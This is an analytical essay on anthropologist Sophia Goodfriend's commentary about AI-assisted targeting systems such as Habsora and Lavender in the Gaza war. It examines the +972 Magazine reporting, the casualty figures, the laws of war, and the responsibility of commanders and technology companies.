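# Sophia Goodfriend on AI-assisted targeting in the Gaza war

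## Goodfriend and the reports she comments on

Sophia Goodfriend is an anthropologist and journalist who studies how artificial intelligence is changing war in Israel and the Palestinian territories. For her doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024), she spent three years doing fieldwork with Israeli intelligence veterans, Palestinian advocates and influencers, and civilians living with the conflict. She argued that algorithmic systems had extended the Israeli army's reach into the most intimate parts of Palestinian life, and that the economic value of such technology had detached soldiers and strategists from the aim of reducing bloodshed. She is now a research fellow at Pembroke College, Cambridge, and a non-resident fellow of the Middle East Initiative at Harvard's Belfer Center, and is completing two books based on fieldwork in the region.

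She also writes for general readers in outlets including Foreign Policy, The Baffler, the Boston Review and +972 Magazine, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's profile *Sophia Goodfriend*. Her doubts about military AI predate the Gaza war. In a July 2023 post on the London Review of Books blog, she contrasted the Israeli military's promise of more precise and humane automated warfare with an assault on Jenin that had just killed twelve Palestinians and displaced three thousand.

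Yuval Abraham, a journalist and filmmaker based in Jerusalem, broke the stories about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza in two investigations for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Goodfriend also writes for +972, so when she relies on those investigations she is commenting on a colleague's work. Her article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (2024) appeared in +972 as a follow-up, three weeks after the second investigation. She credited Abraham's reporting again in *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare* (2026), an essay on the documentary that he and Rachel Szor made from interviews with anonymous officers and reservists who had planned air strikes. Goodfriend has also interviewed intelligence veterans, but the figures most readers associate with the subject come from Abraham's sources.

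### The two investigations

The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with an air campaign but did not have enough approved targets for it. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet exchange from about 48 hours into the war, reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the IDF said it had struck 15,000.

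Abraham took up that change in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023. His seven sources were serving or former Israeli intelligence personnel, among them people from military intelligence and the air force who had worked on operations in Gaza. He also used Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official Israeli statements. Fifteen thousand targets in 35 days is about 430 a day, whereas the air force struck an average of 100 to 140 a day in the wars of 2014 and 2021. Sources who served in those wars said that even this slower pace had used up every target of military value. Abraham wanted to know why the army had not run out of targets this time.

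His answer had three parts. Commanders had widened their authority to bomb targets that were not distinctly military, they had loosened the limits on expected civilian deaths, and they were using an AI system called Habsora ("The Gospel") to propose targets faster than analysts could.

The IDF itself had announced on 2 November that it was using Habsora, which it described as a way to produce targets "at a fast pace" while improving the quality of intelligence. The army had set up an AI-based targets division in 2019. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff quoted by +972 Magazine, said that in the past the army sometimes created 50 targets in Gaza in a year, whereas the division's system generated 100 new ones every day in the 2021 war. One of Abraham's sources who had worked in the division compared it to a factory where superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced.

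Habsora marks structures. According to the sources, the targets in Gaza fell roughly into four groups: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and what the army calls "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on power targets in earlier wars said that a link to Hamas somewhere in the building was used to justify the strike, but that the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were power targets, but this doesn't show how many of those buildings Habsora had proposed.

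The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), appeared on 3 April and dealt with how people were marked as targets. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets for assassination. He identifies several of them only by an initial. The Guardian's own account, which Ednews reposted, relies on the same six officers' testimony, which Abraham's outlets shared with the newspaper before publication. The IDF disputes much of what the officers said.

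### The reported process, from surveillance data to strike

Before the war, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior commander, find their address and contact details, and establish when they were home. Analysts could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, regardless of rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands. This expansion created the demand for automation.

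Lavender was the tool for identifying those lower-ranking members. According to the officers, it draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The presentation described either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, which used "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, the algorithm receives some people whom analysts have already labelled as militants and a much larger number with no label, and infers which of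 the unlabelled people resemble the labelled ones.

No outsider has seen which characteristics Lavender uses. The examples usually cited (sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, moving house often) come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200 described how to build a similar "target machine". One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. If the training data labels such people as militants, the software will give higher ratings to others who live and communicate as they do.

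Officers set the rating above which a person became a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. The choice of threshold also affects the best-known number in the report, the some 37,000 Palestinians whom Lavender had marked as suspected militants, according to four of the six officers. B. described 37,000 as the peak of a figure that "changed all the time", depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The figure counts people marked as possible targets, and Abraham does not say how many of them the air force attacked. Later writers have sometimes presented the figure as a minimum. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, writes of "at least 37,000" recommendations, where Abraham's report has "as many as".

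About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved the use of its lists without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. The error rate of about 10 percent comes from this check and counts only people wrongly marked as members of Hamas. Applied to 37,000 people, it would mean 3,700 errors, but lowering the threshold, as officers did, would ordinarily raise the rate. The rate also excludes cases, which B. said happened often, in which a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger and the strike followed the phone.

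The officers said the remaining check on suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Listening to the target's voice could be enough to confirm this. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, handled dozens a day, and contributed nothing as a human beyond "a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds are one officer's account of his own practice and cover confirming the target's identity, after which the strike still needed an assessment of expected civilian deaths. Another source defended the short checks, saying that in war an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders.

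The officers then had to find the person. Because the surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house, the house was the easiest place to look. One of several tracking programs, called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of marked people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One told +972 Magazine that he had added around 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

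Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One source recalled a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after the man had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

Officers needed an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill to decide whether it was permissible. In earlier wars they had checked by watching the house. The sources in Abraham's *‘Lavender’* say that software instead took the number of people registered in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. A house of ten people in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five. The method fails wherever displaced families have crowded into houses still standing, and one source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were sheltering in it.

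Officers compared the estimate with a civilian casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths they could accept in one strike. One source said the threshold for junior militants in the first weeks of the war was up to 20, and another said up to 15. B. remembered the rule changing. He said officers did very little counting at first, then had a limit of 15, which dropped to five after a week and later rose again. The army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. The highest figure in the report is about 300, for the strike of 17 October 2023 on Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's brigade in central Gaza. These figures are limits on expected deaths, and the number killed could be lower or higher. A paramedic at the scene of the Nofal strike counted between 50 and 70 casualties on the first day. For comparison, Abraham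 cites the American general Peter Gersten, who said that in the campaign against Islamic State the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

The army chose bombs according to the target's rank. Three sources said that, to save more expensive munitions, it used only unguided bombs against the junior militants whom Lavender had marked, and that these bombs usually brought down the whole house. A junior militant in a high-rise was safer, because killing him would have required a more precise weapon that the army did not want to use on him. After strikes on junior militants, sources said, the army skipped its usual assessment of who had died, so officers often did not know whether they had killed the target.

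The witnesses disagree on how long this lasted. One officer, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for a week or two at the start and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and one said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes. The figures are from the opening phase of the war, and nothing in the testimony supports applying them to the whole war.

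### Decision support and the law of targeting

Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are decision-support systems, meaning software that recommends or ranks options, or supplies information, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets based on what its sensors detect, without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, does not count the Israeli tools as such weapons, because a human makes and carries out the decision to attack separately from the software. It adds that the tools raise similar problems when people rely on recommendations they cannot check.

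The laws of war therefore apply to the people who use the tools, as they would to people working from a paper file. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duty of distinction, which is to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from military targets and attack only the latter. The duty also binds states as customary law. A score measures how closely someone resembles people already on a list, so a person the law presumes to be a civilian can still score highly. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers.

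Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. An attack on a combatant in his own house can satisfy this rule even if civilians die, but the attacker must compare the harm with the advantage. Andersin, in her Lieber Institute article, argues that this comparison depends on context and on human judgment, which statistical output cannot replace. The IDF say that they make this assessment individually for every target. The officers described an allowance fixed in advance for all suspected junior militants, regardless of the man's importance or what his death would achieve. One of them, A., who served in a target operations room, accepted that killing any Hamas soldier was lawful but objected to the blanket permission to kill up to 20 civilians alongside each one. He told +972 Magazine that under this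 permission "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

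## Her argument about scale, review and civilian deaths

Goodfriend argues that AI-assisted targeting raised the death toll in Gaza by multiplying the attacks that commanders could approve. In her account, software ended the shortage of targets and produced so many that officers had to approve them quickly, with little chance to check each one. Commanders had meanwhile loosened the criteria for who could be attacked and raised the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike, so the additional targets led to many more deaths.

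She made this argument in April 2024, in her follow-up to Abraham's second investigation. She developed it in *Kill Lists*, an essay in the London Review of Books of 10 October 2024, and again in an essay in the New York Review of Books on 27 July 2026. The blog Your Democracy reposted the latter under its own heading, *an elite outfit within israel’s intelligence directorate looks for kids to kill*. Nearly all the numbers in these pieces come from +972 or from Israeli officials. Her own interviews are mostly about what commanders wanted and what the work was like.

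### How software ended the shortage of targets

In the April 2024 article, Goodfriend wrote that the army's systems generated more targets in one day than people could produce in a year. Israeli officers had made such claims before the war, including Kochavi's comparison of 100 targets a day with 50 a year. In the 2026 essay she added another, from the Unit 8200 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined. The speaker, "Colonel Yoav", said his unit had used AI to generate 200 targets during the May 2021 fighting, which would once have taken "almost a year". His estimate of the old pace is about four times Kochavi's, perhaps because they were counting different things. Both men were promoting the technology, and neither figure shows how many of the targets struck after 7 October came from software.

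Goodfriend's interviews help explain why users of a scoring system can get as many targets as they ask for. An intelligence officer who trained conscripts in the late 2010s told her about an earlier algorithm meant to find "lone wolf" attackers before they acted. Its developers used the phone records and social media accounts of known assailants to choose predictors, such as marital status, and then searched for the same features among other Palestinians in the occupied territories. The algorithm gave each person a score from one to ten. "You basically wanted to pick the top 10,000 out of the entire population," the officer said, according to the essay as reposted by Your Democracy. The military arrested people with high scores or put them under further surveillance.

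A ranking like this has no natural cut-off, so its users choose how long the list is. Abraham's sources said they had the same freedom with Lavender and lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. The officer's testimony is first-hand, but he was describing an older, cruder tool, which the army used for surveillance and arrests, not to choose whom to bomb in Gaza.

### Fast approval and thin review

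"With rapid target generation comes the need for rapid authorization," Goodfriend wrote in an April 2024 article. Her main evidence was an officer's 20-second check, reported by +972. There, she wrote that officers spent 20 seconds signing off on individual strikes. *Kill Lists* says commanders "were given as little as twenty seconds" to sign off on bombings. Both descriptions go further than the officer, who spoke only of his own identity checks. She quotes him directly in the 2026 essay.

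Her account of legal review has also changed. In the London Review of Books, she wrote that the new systems let the military bypass many of the analysts, munitions experts and lawyers whose work was once required to approve an attack. In her October 2026 essay on the documentary *NAZA*, she mentioned reports that military lawyers sign off on these operations. Both statements can be true if lawyers still approved strikes but fewer people examined the evidence behind each one. The evidence supports that reading better than the idea that legal review ended.

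It is less clear that the number of targets forced officers to hurry. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he handled dozens a day. Even 90 targets would take only half an hour at that speed. He may have had other duties, but the number of targets alone doesn't explain why he spent so little time on each. The army had also stopped requiring officers to look at the underlying intelligence, and one of Abraham's sources thought that junior militants were not worth more of an officer's time. Policy was therefore at least part of the reason the checks were so short.

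One of Goodfriend's interviewees supports this reading. Alon (a pseudonym) had been an intelligence analyst writing about the West Bank in the late 2010s and was back at his old base within days of the Hamas attack. He said that the simplest thing for the army was "to say, OK, we let the machines do it", and that commanders wanted to bomb hundreds of targets each day. A very similar quotation appears in *Killing at Scale* (2025), a short commentary whose author cites interviews "I conducted" as "Goodfriend 2024". There the reservist says that commanders wanted to bomb "as much as possible, so they let the machines do it". The word "so" makes explicit what the reader has to infer from the earlier version, that the demand for more bombing came first and the army used the software to meet it. Goodfriend does not say whether Alon worked on targets in Gaza.

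Some mistakes would have been hard to catch even with a longer check. At a May 2026 panel, published as Boston Review's *Artificial Reason*, Goodfriend said that the Israeli military's automated translation tools constantly mistranslate words in intercepted Palestinian communications, though she gave no error rate. If a mistranslated message raises someone's score, an officer who confirms only that the target is a man will not catch the mistake.

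### What the work felt like

Goodfriend also argues that the software made officers less inclined to question what they were doing. Her most direct evidence comes from "Isaac", a reservist she met in West Jerusalem in late May 2024 and quoted in *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024), an essay for Document Journal. Isaac had spent the first months of the war at an intelligence base, where he and others were encouraged to use algorithmically generated lists to help coordinate air strikes. He said the targeting systems felt like any other search engine, "like looking up a friend on social media". Users typed a name into a search bar and scrolled through the results.

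Isaac's account supports the reports that intelligence staff used such lists during the war. He is not quoted on how long officers checked a name, how often the software was wrong or how many civilian deaths the rules allowed. The essay also describes Lavender and Where's Daddy?, but in Goodfriend's own words, so a reader can't tell how much of that description came from Isaac. In *Kill Lists* she says her sources confirmed that both tools and Habsora were widely used. Because she gives her interviewees pseudonyms or no name, readers also can't know whether any of them had already spoken to Abraham. If some had, their accounts would not independently confirm his.

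Goodfriend's *Israel, AI, and the Military*, a 2026 conference paper based on interviews with intelligence veterans, builds a broader argument on this kind of testimony. She argues that seeing the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts distances personnel from the violence, which weakens their capacity for moral reasoning and makes killing faster and larger in scale. She calls this weakening a de-skilling effect, meaning that people lose an ability when they stop using it.

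In her essay on *NAZA*, Goodfriend compares the officers in the film with 27 Israeli pilots who signed a letter refusing to take part in operations they called "illegal and immoral". The letter followed a 2002 strike in which a pilot dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City home of Salah Shehadeh, a founder of Hamas's military wing. By her count, the bomb killed him and 14 others. The officers in the film coordinated strikes that killed families in their homes, and one described the work as "fun". Goodfriend concludes that automated warfare has made such killing feel routine.

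The change in attitudes may be real, but the comparison cannot show that software caused it. The officers in the film were working just after the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and pilots and intelligence staff do different jobs. David, a reservist whom Goodfriend interviewed for *Kill Lists*, said he volunteered because of the attack. "I guess I regressed in my thinking," he told her. He and 41 other reservists later publicly refused to keep serving in the war, in a letter that called for a deal to free the hostages but did not mention the number of Palestinian civilians killed. Some reservists still dissented, but the letter is consistent with Goodfriend's view that large numbers of civilian deaths no longer provoked the same protest.

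### Lower standards and higher limits

Goodfriend's argument also depends on the rules for using the list, because a longer list need not produce more civilian deaths if officers attack only when few civilians are nearby. In April 2024 she wrote, relying on Abraham's sources, that officials had lowered the criteria for killing a person at home while raising the civilian casualty threshold. She also quoted the IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said early in the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". In the 2026 essay she added, citing New York Times reporting, that the military had treated money changers and lookouts as valid targets.

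In Goodfriend's own reporting, the best evidence that standards fell is David's testimony. A few days after 7 October, he volunteered for a passive surveillance unit, which the army turned into a targeting unit once the war began. David said many of the people it had been watching in Gaza had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now treated them as possible targets and passed its lists to the air force. Its information was also getting worse, because Gaza's phone networks had failed and people with ties to Hamas's armed wing had discarded their phones and gone into hiding. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he told Goodfriend.

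David blamed the decision to lower his unit's standards on his commander's need to impress the military leadership. In his account, as the London Review of Books essay presents it, software has no particular role in that decision, and a unit working from paper files could have lowered its standards for the same reason. His evidence on casualty thresholds is weaker. He recalled talk of killing hundreds of civilians to reach senior Hamas officials, but the essay does not say he saw an order permitting it.

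Some writers attribute the casualty limits to the software. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review says that "Israeli algorithms" treated 15 to 20 civilian deaths as acceptable for a low-ranking militant. In the testimony that Goodfriend relies on, the army set those limits. The number of attacks and the deaths allowed in each one can change separately. If an army went from 100 strikes that killed one civilian each on average to 1,000 strikes that killed three each, deaths would rise from 100 to 3,000. The additional strikes alone would raise the total to 1,000, and the looser limit would account for the rest. This is why Goodfriend treats faster target generation and permissive rules as parts of the same explanation.

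### Reviewing 37,000 names

At the reported 20 seconds each, checking the 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list would take about 206 hours, which ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in less than three days. If each name took an hour, 100 officers working ten hours a day would need 37 days, so an army that wants to use the whole list quickly has a strong reason to keep checks short.

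This is only an illustration, since it combines the list's reported peak with one officer's pace. The result measures the time spent on one check, not the number of strikes, because the army could approve a name and never find or attack the person.

The 10 percent error rate implies that Lavender wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people, but this figure does not measure deaths. Some of those people may never have been attacked, and some may have survived a strike that killed their relatives. The figure also leaves out every civilian killed beside a correctly identified target, such as family members who die when the air force bombs him at home.

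A reservist who served after 7 October made a similar point to Goodfriend in July 2025. He said that political leaders wanted "massive destruction", and that if an army can produce targets rapidly on a massive scale, "it will still cause enormous amounts of damage" even when the intelligence staff and the air force do everything professionally. His statement, which appears in the essay reposted by Your Democracy, is the clearest support in her interviews for the claim that scale itself is dangerous, though it is his judgment of the campaign and he gave no figures. Ben Daniel makes a related argument about earlier Israeli campaigns, writing that the number of unintended victims grew as bombs became more accurate, because precision became a reason to use force more often.

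### How often the air force struck

Goodfriend has given two figures for the pace of the bombing at its height. In the July 2026 essay she wrote that the air force struck "as frequently as twice every minute", citing the Israeli historian Adam Raz. At the panel in May she had said "once every two minutes", a quarter of that rate. She may have misspoken, or the transcriber may have misheard her. Boston Review warns that the transcript may contain errors.

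Her citation for the higher figure links to a page on the website of the Akevot Institute, where Raz is a researcher. The page's address matches the title of his book, *The Road to October 7*. The institute's notice for a public event, *Ehud Barak and Adam Raz in a conversation*, describes the book as an account of the relationship between Hamas and Netanyahu. The book is a political history, and Goodfriend does not say what military record the strike rate is based on. The figure was already circulating in the first days of the war, when the Indian news outlet Firstpost ran an article on how Israel was bombing Gaza "every 30 seconds". It is unclear whether Raz relied on such reports.

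The military's own target counts give a way to check both figures:

| Figure | Average interval | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfriend's July 2026 essay, citing Raz (peak) | 30 seconds | 2,880 |
| Goodfriend at the May 2026 panel (peak) | 2 minutes | 720 |
| 1,500 targets in about 48 hours | 1.9 minutes | 750 |
| 2,687 targets in the first five days | 2.7 minutes | 537 |
| 15,000 targets in 35 days | 3.4 minutes | 429 |

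The panel figure is close to the average for the first 48 hours. The air force cannot have kept up the essay's pace of two targets a minute for days, since that would come to more than 14,000 targets in five days, and the IDF counted 2,687. The essay's figure could still be right for a short burst, or if Raz was counting individual bombs, because the air force may drop several on one target.

The choice of figure also affects a comparison Goodfriend made at the panel. She said that Israel and the United States had struck Iran once every 77 seconds in 2026, and presented this as an increase on the pace in Gaza. It was an increase if strikes on Gaza peaked at one every two minutes, but if they peaked at two a minute, Gaza was bombed more than twice as fast as Iran.

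The fastest average in the military's counts comes from the first two days of the war, but Abraham's sources said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. That approval therefore cannot explain the initial pace of bombing, although Habsora may have helped produce the targets that were ready when the war began. The counts fit a narrower version of Goodfriend's argument, that software helped the air force keep bombing at a high rate after it had used up its prepared targets.

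## Her argument about who is responsible

When Abraham's report on Lavender appeared in April 2024, some commentators imagined AI weapons that had overpowered their operators and were killing at whim. Goodfriend wrote her follow-up partly to correct this impression. The carnage in Gaza, in her words, was "the result of concerted human decisions". Officers chose to use the software, and a chain of command determined how it was used. The IDF also says, in its own defence, that people make the decisions. Goodfriend concludes from the same fact that military officials are answerable for the results.

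*Killing at Scale*, the 2025 commentary that appears to be hers, makes the argument most fully. It objects to "techno-determinism", the habit of treating technology as what drives events, and starts its explanation with Israeli politics in 2016. That March, a soldier named Elor Azaria shot dead a Palestinian assailant who lay immobilised on the ground in Hebron. When a military court tried Azaria for manslaughter, tens of thousands of Israelis protested that the army was weak. Commanders then adopted deadlier tactics to regain the trust of a public that was moving to the right. AI suited them because the right wanted a more lethal army, while centrists could believe that precise technology kept it humane. Kochavi told reporters in 2021 that AI "makes our fighting more moral".

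This history gives a plausible reason why the army wanted such tools. Goodfriend draws on scholars of Israeli militarism and on public statements, but cites no internal document in which commanders gave that reason.

### The experts she quotes

Ben Saul, a law professor and the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, told Goodfriend that overreliance on these systems made the devastation appear rational. He said that although Israel has military lawyers, a military justice system and rules of engagement, the war fell far short of basic humanitarian rules. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, agreed that the technology was problematic but said that how the army used it also mattered, "and those are human decisions".

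Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, went further. "The problem isn't with the AI," he said, but that it let militaries find a rationale for being more violent and careless in pursuit of an agenda they already had. Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy gave the software a larger role in the violence. She said scoring systems "turn Palestinians into numbers" and let the authorities justify a death with a statistic, and that this was why violence had increased since Israel began to rely on them.

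Merchant and Shtaya disagree about cause. If the software only supplies a pretext, an army intent on violence would find another without it, but if scoring people changes how officers see them, removing the software might save lives. Goodfriend quotes both and does not choose between them. She presents none of the four as having inside knowledge of the systems, so they are interpreting Abraham's findings rather than adding evidence for them.

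### What the politicians said

Goodfriend cites statements by Israeli leaders to show what the decisions were for, but she does not always use their exact words. She writes that President Isaac Herzog proclaimed there were "no innocent civilians" in Gaza, a phrase that appeared in headlines about a press conference he gave in October 2023. In its January 2024 order in South Africa's case against Israel, the International Court of Justice quotes him as saying, "It is an entire nation out there that is responsible." He also said that the military was operating according to international law, and when a reporter asked whether he meant that civilians were legitimate targets, he denied having said so. His words still blame a whole population, but they are less absolute than her version.

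She also writes that, in the early days of the war, cabinet ministers declared it the start of another "Nakba", the Arabic name for the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948. The agriculture minister, Avi Dichter, said on television that Israel was "rolling out the Gaza Nakba", but not until November, five weeks into the war. Ariel Kallner, who called for a Nakba on the first day, was a member of parliament, not a minister. Goodfriend does not name the politicians who wanted Gaza "flattened".

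English versions of the remark by IDF spokesman Daniel Hagari differ. Goodfriend quotes him as saying that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". Al Majalla's *A look at Israel's AI-generated 'mass assassination factory' in Gaza* quotes him as saying it was "on damage and not on accuracy", which implies that the army had set accuracy aside. A longer translation begins "while balancing accuracy with the scope of damage". Goodfriend's version is closer to the longer one, though it omits the mention of accuracy.

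Herzog's office is largely ceremonial and an agriculture minister does not plan air strikes, so statements by people who directed the campaign are better evidence for her thesis. Al Majalla quotes Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, as saying that the strikes were "on a large scale, and not in a surgical manner". In the cabinet exchange about 5,000 targets, Netanyahu answered Halevi, in Ben Daniel's translation, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. *Killing at Scale* translates the same newspaper account as "I'm not interested in targets" and "take down houses". The translations agree in substance, but both rely on one newspaper's report of a closed meeting.

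### The "lone wolf" algorithm

Goodfriend also applies her argument about human decisions to the years when the army built its tools. In the 2026 essay that Your Democracy reposted, she describes Habsora and Lavender as products of more than a decade of military experiments with data about Palestinians. One of the earliest experiments was the algorithm for predicting "lone wolf" attacks. Such attacks had become common by the mid-2010s, and military officials feared another intifada, or uprising.

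It scored Palestinians from one to ten by their resemblance to known attackers, and the unit wanted the 10,000 highest-ranked people. Alon said in the London Review of Books that many of the people the tools ranked were minors.

If the officer who described the list meant the West Bank, 10,000 people would be about one in 300 of its roughly three million Palestinian residents. Ten equal bands would have held about 300,000 people each, so the developers must have made the top band much smaller or ranked people within it, though Goodfriend does not say which.

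A list of this kind would be mostly wrong even if the algorithm were excellent. If 200 of the three million were going to carry out an attack, and the algorithm put all of them in the top 10,000, the other 9,800 people on the list, or 98 percent, would still be harmless. According to Goodfriend, the scores nevertheless let the military rationalise monitoring or detaining people with no security record, and the officer told her that "every Palestinian is a suspect."

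A side-by-side comparison shows the resemblance to Lavender most clearly. Fortune (2024) summarises the kinds of data Lavender reportedly used.

| | "Lone wolf" algorithm | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Risk of a future attack | Membership of an armed group |
| Known examples | Past attackers | Known militants, and some civil defence workers |
| Data | Telecommunications records, social media accounts | Photos, phone data, communication patterns, social media connections |
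| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |
| Reported use of a high score | Surveillance or arrest | Possible assassination |

In both cases, developers began with people the army already regarded as enemies, scored everyone else by resemblance to them, and left officers to decide how far down the ranking to go. Goodfriend makes a strong case that Lavender is a successor in method, but she does not show that engineers built it from the older code. The consequences of a mistake also differ greatly, since the army can release someone it wrongly arrested but cannot undo a killing.

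The shared method matters to the question of responsibility because people make the important choices before any officer sees a name. They choose the examples, the features and the cut-off. Goodfriend quotes Avi, a veteran of Unit 8200 who helped to organise a letter of refusal in 2014, making this point in the London Review of Books. He called sitting in an office and setting the parameters by which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths "the ultimate abdication of responsibility".

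### The technology companies

Goodfriend also holds American technology companies partly responsible. *Militarised AI*, her January 2025 post based on leaked documents, describes how the war increased the army's need for computing power and storage. Some of the reservists the army called up held senior jobs at Google, Microsoft or Amazon in Tel Aviv, and they asked their employers for help. Google gave the army access to its AI assistant Gemini and to Vertex, a platform for applying AI to data sets. Microsoft let the army increase its use of OpenAI's GPT-4 twentyfold through the Azure cloud service. Amazon expanded its storage for data that informed military operations.

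In her Document Journal essay, Goodfriend adds that Google supplied some of the facial recognition algorithms behind classified surveillance databases, and Microsoft supplied speech-to-text software. Ben, a veteran who served in a data unit in 2014, told her that private contractors had worked beside soldiers on his base, building predictive targeting systems and surveillance interfaces. He said some worked for international firms and others for Israeli start-ups, but Goodfriend does not name the companies in the essay.

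These services differ in how close they are to a decision to bomb. A cloud server stores files. Speech-to-text software makes a recorded call searchable, and facial recognition proposes a name for a face. Lavender and Habsora recommend whom or what to attack. *Killing at Scale* says Israeli military units developed the targeting systems, while private firms supplied computing infrastructure and other technology. Goodfriend's evidence does not show that Google, Microsoft or Amazon chose targets. The closest case is a planned use of Gemini, which *Militarised AI* says the army wanted to adapt to sift text or audio and recommend operations, but she does not report that the army did so. The twentyfold rise in GPT-4 use comes without a starting figure and doesn't show what soldiers asked the model to do.

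Infrastructure can still be essential to an air campaign. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's computing centre, told a conference in July 2024 that working with the companies had given the military "very significant operational effectiveness". Soldiers described retrieving classified information from Amazon's servers for lethal bombardments. A company may also have little control over how the army uses a product. In April 2024 Goodfriend cited a New York Times report that the army was using a Google image database to identify people in Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who campaigned against the company's Israeli contracts, told her the system had been trained on family photographs and that the army's use of it violated Google's policies.

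Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told her that the companies risked liability for aiding and abetting a serious crime. That would be hard to prove. International tribunals have generally required that the accused knew of the crime and contributed substantially to it, and the statute of the International Criminal Court also requires that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The court can try only individuals, so a case there would have to be against executives.

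Goodfriend quotes a reply from a Google spokeswoman, who said in April 2024, before the leak, that Google did not aim this work at secret or military uses connected with weapons or spying. Goodfriend quotes no reply from Amazon or Microsoft in her essays. In May 2025 Microsoft said that its reviews had found no evidence that the army had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

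Three months later the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and that intelligence officers had used this archive to research bombing targets. Microsoft opened another review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company was responding to surveillance, not to air strikes, and its other work with Israel continued. Still, the decision shows that a supplier of infrastructure can withdraw it, which strengthens Goodfriend's view that companies have a choice.

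In the Document Journal essay, Goodfriend makes her broadest claim. She writes that people everywhere help train the algorithms behind bombing campaigns whenever they go online, even by posting a selfie. This claim is weaker, because a person who uploads a photograph does not know where it will end up and cannot stop a strike. That person could be called responsible only in a much weaker sense than the officer who set the civilian casualty threshold.

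### What AI explains if people decide

At the Boston Review panel in May 2026, Goodfriend gave two reasons for writing so much about software even if the destruction came from human decisions. One was that automation lets militaries act faster and on a larger scale. An account in the NZ Herald supports her on Gaza. According to that account, when the army's prepared bank of targets ran low, Habsora quickly generated hundreds more, so the campaign continued without interruption.

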